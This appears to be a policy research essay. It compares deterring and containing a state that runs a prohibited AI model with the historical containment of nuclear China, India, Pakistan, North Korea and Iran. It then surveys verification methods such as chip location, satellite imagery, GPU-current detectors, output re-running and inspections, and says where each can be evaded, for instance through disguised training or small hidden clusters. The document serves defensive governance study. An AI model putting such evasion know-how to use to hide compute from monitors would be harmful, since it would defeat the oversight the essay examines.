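No state can yet have threatened retaliation for the use of a prohibited AI model, because no agreement in force prohibits any AI model. There is also no well-known government declaration that threatens retaliation specifically for the use of an AI model. Existing threats would cover some of the effects of such use. For example, an AI-run attack that destroyed a country's electricity supply might fall within the non-nuclear strategic attacks for which the United States reserved a nuclear response in 2022. That policy depends on the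 damage, so it would apply equally if human hackers had carried out the attack.

States have also made promises about their own use of AI. In the 2022 review, the U.S. Department of Defense committed the United States to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements limit one dangerous use of AI, but they include no threat against a state that ignores them.

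*AI Security Priorities* recently called for an American deterrence policy on AI, based on consultations with more than 20 industry leaders, government officials and other experts. They ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important of the proposed priorities. They wanted clear government policies to protect developers by deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. A threat against use would instead protect other countries from a developer's model.

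A credible threat against theft would make it less likely that a state could acquire a prohibited model by stealing it. But a possessor of such a model could likewise threaten to retaliate against anyone who sabotaged the data centre where it ran. If the United States declared all sabotage of AI facilities unacceptable, it would later find it harder to justify sabotaging a possessor's facilities. It could avoid this by limiting the declaration to AI projects that comply with international agreements, just as its promise not to use nuclear weapons covers only states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

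## From preventing proliferation to containing nuclear states

When governments fail to stop a state from getting nuclear weapons, they usually do more than threaten to punish their use. They also try to protect the state's neighbours, slow the growth of its arsenal and stop crises from turning into wars. Under this policy, called containment, they accept that the state has the weapon but limit what it can gain from it. The United States moved towards containment with China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and American analysts wrote a detailed plan for containing Iran.

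### China in 1964

President Kennedy worried so much about China's nuclear programme that he talked of sending an unidentifiable aircraft to destroy it. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that his officials began contingency plans for air attacks, considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan and asked the Soviet Union to act jointly with the United States, but it refused.

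They did all this without a thorough study of what a Chinese bomb would change. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, carried one out in 1963 and concluded that the bomb would not alter the balance of power in East Asia. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study found that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the basic asymmetry between the United States and China, and that "present policies require no change".

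On 15 September 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting the test go ahead, and he agreed. They ruled out an unprovoked American attack but kept open the possibility of striking China's nuclear sites if Chinese aggression led to fighting. Johnson was cautious partly because he was running for election as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. When the administration approached the Soviet ambassador again ten days later, he took a Chinese bomb for granted.

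The United States then tried to limit the bomb's political effects. The State Department announced on 29 September that a test might be near, partly to make it less of a shock. After the explosion on 16 October, Johnson reaffirmed American defence commitments in Asia. A committee he appointed under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, advised against attacking China's facilities and recommended a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It also suggested drawing China into arms control. Meanwhile, officials restricted exports of advanced technology, used the prospect of Chinese missiles to justify missile defences, and monitored the programme by satellite. Secretary of State Dean Rusk encouraged studies of a "nuclear weapons bank" that India could draw on in a confrontation with China, so that it would not need to build its own weapons.

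Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good, since China did not turn on its neighbours once it had the bomb. But Mao Zedong's aims were more limited than Kennedy realised, so China's restraint doesn't prove that containment worked. Containment failed to keep the arsenal small. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China’s dangerous nuclear game*, American military intelligence predicted in 2024 that China would have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

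### India and Pakistan after 1998

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974. It tested weapons in May 1998, and its prime minister cited China's arsenal as a reason. Pakistan tested its own weapons within three weeks. American law required President Clinton to cut off military sales, most aid and government credit to both countries. The United Nations Security Council demanded that they stop testing, called on them to end their weapons programmes and urged them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

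The penalties soon weakened. By mid-July Congress had exempted credit for food exports, partly because American farmers stood to lose wheat sales to Pakistan. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, allowed India to buy civilian nuclear technology even though it had never joined the treaty. Neither country has tested again, but both kept their weapons and built more.

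Washington had in practice given up on disarming India and Pakistan and settled for preventing nuclear war and further proliferation. The two governments also took some precautions themselves. *If All Else Fails* (Kahl, Pattani and Stokes, 2013) reports that they agreed to warn each other of ballistic missile tests and nuclear accidents, and to tighten control over their weapons to prevent accidental or unauthorized launches.

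### North Korea after 2006

The containment of North Korea began long before its first nuclear test. American intelligence judged in 1993 that the country had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. From then on, according to Kahl and colleagues, American presidents treated it as a nuclear power and were much less willing to attack it, although they did not know whether it had built any weapons. It did not test one until October 2006, and the explosion was smaller than expected.

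The Security Council demanded that North Korea abandon its weapons completely and imposed sanctions. North Korea carried out five more tests by September 2017. Its opponents responded with tighter sanctions, searches of suspect cargo, missile defences and stronger promises to South Korea and Japan, as well as the threats against nuclear use described earlier. United Nations and North Korean officers also had a communication line across the demilitarised zone. Unlike in South Asia, the United States never dropped disarmament as a stated goal, and repeated it in 2026.

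Kahl and colleagues wrote in 2013 that other countries mostly remained resolved to isolate North Korea, but that has become harder to say. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored the sanctions. India and Pakistan escaped their penalties because the United States wanted their help, and North Korea has begun to escape some of its own for a similar reason. A state with a prohibited model might also make itself useful, for example by offering other governments access to the model.

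### The plan for Iran

Iran is the case in which analysts argued most openly about containment before it was needed. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, made an early argument for it in *We Can Live with a Nuclear Iran*, published in The New York Times in 2006. He considered three dangers. Iran might give a bomb to terrorists, but it would risk the victim tracing the weapon and retaliating. It might blackmail its neighbours, but they could rely on American protection, and giving in once would invite further demands. It might also become more aggressive, believing that nobody would dare attack a nuclear state. Posen thought this last danger was manageable because Iran's conventional weapons were obsolete and nuclear threats would expose it to a pre-emptive strike.

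He also doubted that Iran's neighbours would rush to build bombs. Egypt depended on foreign aid, Turkey had American guarantees through NATO, and Saudi Arabia would need years to develop the necessary industry. The Belfer Center's *Nightmare Time* agrees with him that a direct attack on Israel or the United States would be suicidal for the Iranian regime, but disputes his confidence that Iran would not pass a weapon on. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, warned that containment was neither easy nor low-risk, and might require a far larger American force in the Middle East than before.

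In a speech on 4 March 2012, President Obama said, "I do not have a policy of containment" (quoted by Tehran Bureau, 2012). The Los Angeles Times' *Obama rejects ‘bluster’ over Iran but assures Israel’s supporters* (2012) explains that by containment he meant living with an Iranian nuclear weapon and hoping to deter its use. He promised to prevent Iran from getting one, by force if necessary.

A year later, Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon official responsible for the Middle East until 2011, and his colleagues published the fullest plan for containing a nuclear Iran, although they supported Obama's policy of prevention. They thought the United States was unlikely to give in deliberately, but saw three other ways prevention could fail. Iran might get close enough to a bomb to finish one before anyone could react. It might build one at a secret site. Or an attack might do little damage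 and make Iran's leaders more determined.

Their strategy had five components, most of which have a rough counterpart for AI.

| Component | Plan for Iran | Possible equivalent for a prohibited model |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Threaten nuclear retaliation for nuclear use and extend guarantees to neighbours | Announce penalties for use and promise to help any state that the model attacks |
| Defence | Strengthen missile defences, computer networks and forces in the Gulf | Repair software flaws and prepare essential services to run without their usual computers |
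| Disruption | Support Iran's rivals and act against the armed groups it sponsors | Act against companies and militias that run the model for the possessor |
| De-escalation | Promise no first use of nuclear weapons, open hotlines and limit war aims | Promise not to attack a possessor that refrains, and set up a channel for reporting accidents |
| Denuclearisation | Keep sanctions and intercept nuclear and missile parts | Restrict chips, and offer to relax the limits in return for inspections |

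These components partly conflict. Kahl and colleagues note that weakening Iran and disrupting its influence would increase hostility, while hotlines and confidence-building require some trust. They also reject regime change as part of containment, because Iranian leaders who expected the United States to overthrow them whatever they did would have little to lose by using a nuclear weapon. In a crisis, Kahl and colleagues would avoid striking Iran's command systems, because its leaders might think an attack meant to destroy them had begun.

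The plan would also have conflicted with Obama's other goals. It would have kept ships and aircraft in the Gulf that he wanted to send to Asia, tied the United States more closely to Arab monarchies it hoped to see reform, and made nuclear weapons more important in American strategy when he wanted to reduce their role. Containing a state with a prohibited model would require similar choices, since a government that restricted chip sales to that state might also need its cooperation on trade or climate.

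Iran did not test a bomb in the years that followed, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons. Kahl and colleagues had warned in 2013 that this step would greatly shorten the time Iran needed to make bomb material.

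In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Shortly before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and by the end of 2025 inspectors still could not say where all of this uranium was. The 2013 plan had predicted that Iran would respond to an attack by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or at least cooperating much less with inspectors. United Nations sanctions returned in September 2025. The attacks had badly damaged the facilities by then, but they had also left other governments less sure of what Iran still had. An attack on a possessor's data centres could similarly destroy the chips without revealing where copies of the model were.

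### Whether a fallback invites violation

If a government explains how it would live with a violation, a potential violator may conclude that it can get away with one. Kahl and colleagues agreed that by 2013 Obama could not withdraw his promise to prevent an Iranian bomb without appearing to accept one and making allies doubt his other promises. Even their own plan for containing a nuclear Iran raised the suspicion that the administration would accept one. Washington Examiner's *Think Tank Aligned With Obama Gets Ready for a Nuclear Iran* stressed their links to the administration, and according to CNAS (2013), which published the plan, Kahl acknowledged that outlining a "Plan B" carried political risks. States that drafted a ban on certain AI models would face the same suspicion if they also published rules for how a violator could use one.

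The deterring states could instead plan in private. *The Potential Consequences of a Nuclear Armed Iran* (2010), a study that became public through litigation, examines how the United States could respond once Iran had a nuclear capability, not how to prevent it. Private planning lets a government prepare sanctions, defences and messages without announcing that it expects to fail. But if the plans leak, the government may look as if it had been lying about its intentions. A secret threat also deters no one, so the deterring states would have to tell the possessor about it as soon as they discovered the model, and hope that the possessor had not already started using it.

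Another answer is to punish the violation even if the violator keeps what it built. Kahl and colleagues would have kept sanctions on a nuclear Iran, and tightened them if possible, so that no treaty member could break the rules without penalty. The sanctions would also slow Iran's missile programme, and they could be eased in exchange for later limits. A ban on AI models could likewise keep separate penalties for illegal training in place after the model exists. But other states may tire of such penalties before the violator does, as they did with India and Pakistan.

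The strongest argument for planning for containment is that prevention can fail. Critical Threats Project's *Containing and Deterring a Nuclear Iran* (2011) warned that containment might be "thrust upon us" at an unpredicted moment, and that little thought had gone into what it would require. An absolute promise of prevention can also be hard to abandon. Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Could a nuclear-armed Iran be contained?* (2013) argued that Obama might feel he had to attack merely because he had staked American credibility on that promise.

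Whether planning in public is worthwhile depends on how much it encourages violations and how much it helps afterwards. Let *p* be the probability that prevention fails without a published plan, and Δ the amount by which publishing one raises this probability. Let *L* be the harm if prevention fails and nobody has prepared, and *M* the smaller harm if they have. Publishing reduces the expected harm when

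(*p* + Δ)*M* < *pL*, or Δ < *p*(*L* − *M*)/*M*

If *p* is 0.2, *L* is 100 and *M* is 60 (invented numbers), a published plan is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of failure by less than about 0.13. If *p* is only 0.02, the limit is about 0.013. The objection is therefore strongest when prevention works well. A training ban that depended on finding every hidden data centre and stopping every theft would probably not work that well, so its members would have good reason to plan for failure. They should also compare publication with private planning, which may prepare them nearly as well while encouraging violators less.

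The length of the warning also matters. American intelligence had watched China's programme for years before its first test in 1964, and had treated North Korea as a nuclear state for more than a decade before that country's first test. If other states found out about a prohibited model only after it was running, they might have weeks to agree on penalties, which seems too little time to negotiate a policy from scratch.

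### The stability-instability paradox

Deterring the worst uses of a weapon can make smaller conflicts more likely. If nuclear weapons make all-out war too dangerous for both sides, each may feel safer starting a limited fight, because it expects the other to avoid escalation. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox.

India and Pakistan fought such a war a year after their tests. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers, some disguised as militants, crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts near the Indian town of Kargil. From there they could fire on the main road to Indian forces further north. India discovered them in May and recaptured many of the posts with infantry, artillery and air strikes, but its government ordered the air force not to cross the line. In July, under pressure from Clinton, Pakistan's prime minister agreed to withdraw. The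 war killed more than 500 Indian soldiers and at least several hundred people on the Pakistani side.

Nuclear weapons could have encouraged the incursion by making it riskier for India to respond. Suppose that an Indian response has probability *e* of leading to nuclear war, which would do India harm *D*. Leaving aside ordinary military losses and expenses, India gains by responding only if doing so prevents harm greater than *eD*. If *D* is 10,000 units and *e* is 1 per cent, India should tolerate any incursion that harms it by less than 100. If India can reduce *e* to 0.1 per cent by fighting only on its own side of the line, the threshold falls to 10, so limiting the response made it easier for India to respond at all.

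Kargil is not conclusive evidence. India had seized the nearby Siachen Glacier in 1984, before either country had an open nuclear arsenal, so surprise occupations of mountain positions were not new. India may also have kept to its side of the line partly to win foreign support. But Kahl and colleagues see a wider pattern in which states that have just acquired nuclear weapons start or support more small conflicts, at least at first, citing North Korean provocations and Pakistan's support for militants. The State Department's study of China, quoted in The Diplomat, similarly predicted "military probing operations" and fairly small border wars. In 1969 China and the Soviet Union, both nuclear powers by then, fought on their border.

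If the deterring states threatened severe retaliation for using the model to shut down a power grid, the possessor could still use it to steal trade secrets, spread propaganda or break into a ministry's email. It might do so more often because it knew where the severe response began. If it also had nuclear weapons, other states would have to weigh the risk of escalation each time they responded. Kahl and colleagues raise a related objection to what they call "containment lite", in which the United States would rely on warnings, existing forces and a small regional presence. They think this would probably stop a direct Iranian attack on the United States, the least likely danger, but not the lesser aggression they expected. The deterring states would similarly need milder penalties for small uses of a model, which they could impose without much risk of war.

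### How a model differs from an arsenal

A nuclear state gets much of what it wants from a bomb without exploding it. Mao believed that even a few weapons would raise China's international prestige, and a small arsenal can discourage an invasion while in storage. Deterring a state from using its weapons therefore leaves it most of the benefit it sought. A prohibited model, however, is valuable mainly while it is running, so a state that refrains from using it gives up more research, software or military planning every month.

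A restriction on chips or trade that continues until the use stops would deter use of a model better than a single act of retaliation, because the benefit of running the model also continues. Suppose detection is certain and, to use invented numbers, running a model brings its possessor 2 units of benefit a month. A single penalty of 30 units outweighs a year of use, worth 24, but not two years, worth 48. A penalty of 3 units a month outweighs the benefit for as long as the penalty lasts. However, other states would have to maintain the restriction for years, and the United States lifted the last of its test-related sanctions on India and Pakistan after little more than three years.

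Unlike a bomb, a model may also help to build its successor. Kahl and colleagues designed their plan for an Iranian arsenal of perhaps a dozen weapons. They reasoned that any larger force would first have to reach that size, and that sanctions could then slow its growth by blocking imports of missile engines, guidance units and materials for solid fuel. China took decades to go from one test to hundreds of warheads. A possessor that used its model for AI research might need much less time, and would already have some of the knowledge needed for the next model. Containment would therefore have to limit research early, even though research looks less threatening than an attack.

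A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because the first state to reach AGI would gain such an advantage that its rivals would rush out unsafe systems to beat it. By contrast, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Nobody could test such a strike in real conditions, he reasons, and the defender could use decoys, isolated networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, nuclear-armed states could continue to contain a state with AGI even after falling far behind in AI. States without nuclear weapons would need their protection, much as America's Asian allies did after China's nuclear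 test.

A prohibited model could also spread faster than nuclear weapons because its weights can be copied. Posen argued that Saudi Arabia would need years to build a nuclear industry, which would give the United States time to offer guarantees and apply pressure. A neighbour that bought or stole a model's weights could run a copy as soon as it had suitable chips. Kahl and colleagues wanted to expand the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which nearly 100 countries cooperate in stopping shipments of weapons and related materials. Searching ships can uncover centrifuge parts, but it would not stop a state from getting model weights over a network.

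A prohibited AI model is somewhat easier to contain than a nuclear weapon because it needs chips to run. A finished bomb needs maintenance but little new equipment each time its owner threatens to use it, whereas using a model on a national scale requires many chips. States that control the supply of advanced chips could therefore limit how widely a model was used, though they could do little to stop someone from running one copy on a small cluster.

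Other states would also need to know that the model existed. In 1964 American satellites photographed the test tower at Lop Nur in western China more than two months before the explosion. But in August the CIA predicted that the test would come after the end of the year, because it wrongly assumed that China's bomb would use plutonium. The explosion itself provided much clearer evidence. Burr and Richelson report that eleven of thirteen suitable American stations detected its electromagnetic pulse, and that aircraft collected radioactive debris, which showed that the bomb had used uranium.

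A state can hide a nuclear arsenal, as South Africa did, and Israel has never officially acknowledged its own. But a state that wants its bomb to frighten others must let them know or suspect that it has one. By contrast, the possessor of a prohibited AI model could benefit for months by secretly using it for research. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure in a narrow field, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. A data centre that designs medicines could switch to running a prohibited model without looking any different from outside.

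## Whether use of a model can be observed

The deterring states have to notice the use of a prohibited model before they can punish it. By the earlier inequality, the less likely they are to notice it, the heavier the punishment they must threaten. They can look for the model's effects, such as a cyberattack or a new missile, or watch the computers that would have to run the model.

### What each use gives away

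A public service is the easiest use to observe, because the possessor has to tell customers that it exists. Anyone can buy access and test how capable it is, which may rule out an older model but would not prove which weights produced the answers. The service also produces records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) studied the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that their commercial services already meter each request and link it to an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default. A government can demand such records from companies under its own jurisdiction, but a foreign possessor would probably not share them.

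Cyber operations range from obvious to nearly invisible. The owners of a power station know at once if an attack shuts it down, but they may not notice a spy who copies files, because everything keeps working. In the SolarWinds campaign, which the American government blamed on Russian intelligence, hackers had access to the networks of government agencies and companies for months before a security firm noticed in December 2020. A prohibited model might work faster or attack more targets at once, and investigators could take that as a hint of automation. But a large team of human hackers with lawful AI tools could produce the same pattern.

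A new weapon usually becomes visible when its possessor builds or tests it, though some kinds are much easier to see than others. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Volpe's work on arms control: missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Seeing either kind of weapon does not reveal who designed it. Analysts can tell from debris what a bomb was made of, as they did after China's first test, but not whether engineers or a model designed it.

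Persuasion campaigns have to reach people, so their messages are visible even when the sponsor is hidden. Researchers can look for accounts that post at the same times or repeat the same arguments. However, lawful models also write fluent propaganda, so investigators who prove that a text was machine-written still learn very little about which model wrote it. If the model talks to people one at a time in private chats, only those people and the platform see the messages. The campaign's effect is even harder to measure, because voters change their minds for many reasons.

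Faster research shows up in papers, patents and products if the possessor publishes or sells the results, but a country's research may also speed up because it has hired more scientists. If the possessor keeps the results secret, outsiders may notice only a lack of publications. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Silence from a country's AI researchers might be a similar clue, but companies also stop publishing to protect trade secrets.

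Using a model to advise leaders leaves almost no sign that another state could observe. A single copy of the model can provide the advice, and a decision looks the same from abroad whether a model or a general suggested it. Officials may also start using AI before their government formally arranges it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, when the Pentagon awarded contracts in 2025 to bring language models into everyday military work, many officers were already using such tools informally. A foreign agency that watched only the contracts would have learned of this use after it had begun. To learn that a leader was consulting a prohibited model, another state would probably need a source close to that leader.

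In most of these cases, other states can see that something has happened, but not that a model caused it. That is enough for a threat to retaliate for serious damage abroad, if they can also establish who was responsible. But if the threat applies whenever the possessor runs the model outside closed tests, they need evidence that the model ran. An achievement that people and lawful models clearly could not have produced would be such evidence. This evidence would be stronger if the training ban held everywhere else, because lawful models would then improve only slowly.

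A permitted model can do more if it is given more computing time. Ansari gives the example of an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it samples many answers or reasons at length. The lower figure is the limit in the MIRI draft agreement. A state accused of using a prohibited model could therefore claim that it had run a permitted one with a lot of computing time.

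### Finding the chips

Monitoring the computers gives more direct evidence, but much of it depends on the possessor's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods a state can use on its own from those that require access or special hardware. A state that has already broken a training ban may refuse both the access and the hardware.

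| Method | What it can show | Access needed | Works without the possessor's consent? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | None on the ground | Yes | In use, but weak for small sites |
| Sales, customs and bank records | Roughly how many chips a state has | Records of sellers, shippers and banks | Yes, if other countries share them | In use for other controlled goods |
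| Location reports from chips | Where each chip is | Secure functions in or beside the chip | No, unless the chips already report | Needs better security |
| Electricity records | Large, steady consumption | Data from the power company | Only through espionage | Crude |
| Power and network sensors | What kind of work chips are doing | Equipment inside the data centre | No | Laboratory tests |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared outputs came from the declared model | Weights, records and a trusted computer | No | Works technically, not yet part of any agreement |
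| Inspections | Which chips are present and how they are connected | Entry to the site | No | Long established for nuclear sites |
| Espionage | Potentially anything, including who gave the orders | A human source or a way into the network | Yes | In use, with unknown reliability |
| Whistleblowers | The same | A safe way for insiders to report | Yes | Available now, but depends on individuals |

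*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many chips outsiders could find. Epoch looked only for large data centres and located sites with about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remainder to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is or what it is running.

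Satellites can find some of the sites directly. In one open study, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all the smaller ones. Large data centres need distinctive cooling equipment, whereas smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this threshold comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Still, by the earlier estimate, a possessor could run hundreds of copies of its model at a site that satellites would probably miss.

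Electricity records have a similar weakness. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computing power from its electricity consumption, much as economists have compared energy use with reported growth to check whether China exaggerated its economic figures. This works best for very large sites, which are few. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s, but many other businesses also use that much power.

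Chips could report their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a system in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the servers time its replies. Light travels about 600 kilometres in two milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time cannot be more than 300 kilometres from the server. The system works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. The system would help track new chips, but the possessor may already own thousands that do not report their location.

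### Telling what the chips are doing

Even a complete map of the world's chips would not show which of them were running a prohibited model. Researchers have made more progress on the related problem of telling training from inference. In a large training run, many chips repeat the same steps and repeatedly exchange adjustments to the weights. During inference, the workload varies with incoming requests, and separate copies of the model run mostly independently. These differences affect how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange.

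Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether an inspector could detect prohibited training from electric current alone. He clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a small model or running it. He trained a detector only on permitted work, which was inference and idling, and it flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training he had tried to disguise. When he ran it continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

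Earlier detectors did well too, but were easier to fool. Kimpson reports that two systems trained on labelled examples reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but that one of them caught only 43 per cent of AI training that was disguised in a way it had not learned. His own detector depends on accurate recordings of permitted work. Some errors in the recordings produce constant false alarms, which inspectors would notice, but others make the detector miss training without warning. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running known training on the chip and checking that the alarm goes off.

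Kimpson points out that a verifier can measure current without the operator's help. But someone still has to attach a probe inside the data centre and record the permitted work beforehand, so the possessor would have to let inspectors in at least once. Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues instead used network traffic to identify learning and inference, but they did so in edge computing, where small devices share their work with nearby servers, which is a very different setting from a state's guarded data centre.

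Most of these methods were designed to enforce a limit on training, on the assumption that inference is harmless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with outside connections fast enough to send text to users but too slow to join a larger training run efficiently. This would make training easier to prevent but leave inference almost unaffected. To enforce a threat against use, inspectors would have to distinguish one model's inference from another's. Measuring the electrical current might help if the two models differed greatly in size or design, but a prohibited model could closely resemble a lawful one.

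An inspector can test whether an operator used a prohibited model by re-running samples of its work. The operator records its inputs and outputs and states which model it used. The inspector then runs some of the inputs through that model on a separate computer and compares the results with the recorded outputs. If the operator named a lawful model but ran a prohibited one, the outputs should differ.

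Rounding complicates the comparison. A computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large model performs a huge number of these additions across several chips, so an honest operator's results might differ slightly from the inspector's. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector can reproduce outputs exactly on Nvidia hardware if the software avoids one class of operations and the operator has recorded details such as the type of chip, the exact weights and how the chips shared the work.

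The inspector needs to check only a small sample. If a fraction *f* of the declared outputs is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*

With 300 checks, an operator that falsifies 1 per cent of its outputs has about a 95 per cent chance of getting caught. That chance does not depend on the size of the service, which helps explain the paper's estimate that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough to check an inference service of any size.

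An inspector who re-runs samples of a model's outputs can sample only those that the operator has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat undeclared work as a separate problem, whether it uses spare time on known chips or undisclosed data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses undeclared work on known chips by checking all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, so that the operator can show it ran nothing else. Neither method can be applied to a cluster that the possessor has kept secret.

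### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, see how they are connected and install sensors, but they would also learn things unrelated to the agreement. Daley warns that the same cluster may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so records of its activity could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better analysis makes violations easier to detect but also lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected state may then restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

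Governments also disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley points out that neither number followed from the science. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. A possessor and the deterring states could similarly argue for years over how many data centres to open to inspectors while the model kept running.

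The possessor might also refuse all inspections. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat the refusal itself as a violation, or as a sign that the state is hiding something. The deterring states could then respond without proof that anyone had run the model. But a state may refuse because it fears espionage, so retaliating severely for a refusal alone would be risky. Restricting chip sales until the state admits inspectors would be easier to justify.

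Whistleblowers and spies could provide evidence that sensors cannot record, such as what the model was for and whether a leader followed its advice. Baker and colleagues think these sources and staff interviews could be available soonest, because they do not require new technology. They expect determined states to be able to get around most technical methods until there has been much more research. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who reported the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. The bank settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. An engineer in a possessor state might face prison or worse, so the deterring states would probably have to offer asylum as well as money.

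### Why inference is harder to police than training

Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", which can leave evidence before the model is complete. The methods Baker and colleagues examine are meant for activities on that scale, with thousands of chips running for several months. Copies of a finished model, however, can work independently, at different sites and times. A state might use one for an afternoon to plan a single operation, then not run it again for a month.

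Prohibited inference also resembles lawful inference, which will become increasingly common. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* forecasts that inference will account for more than half of all AI computing by 2030. It describes training as concentrated on large campuses, while demand for inference leads companies to build in and near cities so they can respond to users quickly.

Little AI regulation covers inference. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Ansari finds that neither threshold covers inference. He also rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but he considers none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. Many depend on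 the provider to keep honest records, and here the provider would be whoever possesses the prohibited model. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, is more sceptical of AI arms control in general. It argues that counting and capping works for weapons, but that AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over the computing power, factories, talent and energy behind it. This is a serious objection to any rule that requires outsiders to judge what a model is for, but it is less damaging to limits on scale, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Large-scale use still requires many chips, so the deterring states could ask to inspect the sites that held them.

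### The dispute over observability

MAIM, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, also depends on states being able to spot a rival's bid for dominance in time to sabotage it. MIRI identifies a similar assumption in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries be willing to bomb data centres that break a moratorium.

Jason Ross Arnold challenges this assumption in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that states can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. His main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It was developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

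Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and that the work will be spread across many laboratories. Espionage could also provoke a crisis, or help the spying state to build superintelligence itself. He thinks mistakes could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage it for no good reason, or miss a new kind of model and let China win.

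Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened states might attack early anyway, and that MAIM would at least add inspections and talks that reduce the risk of error. They also say that most projections allow months or years for automated research to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Their essay and Arnold's both appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which Hendrycks edits and his centre funds.

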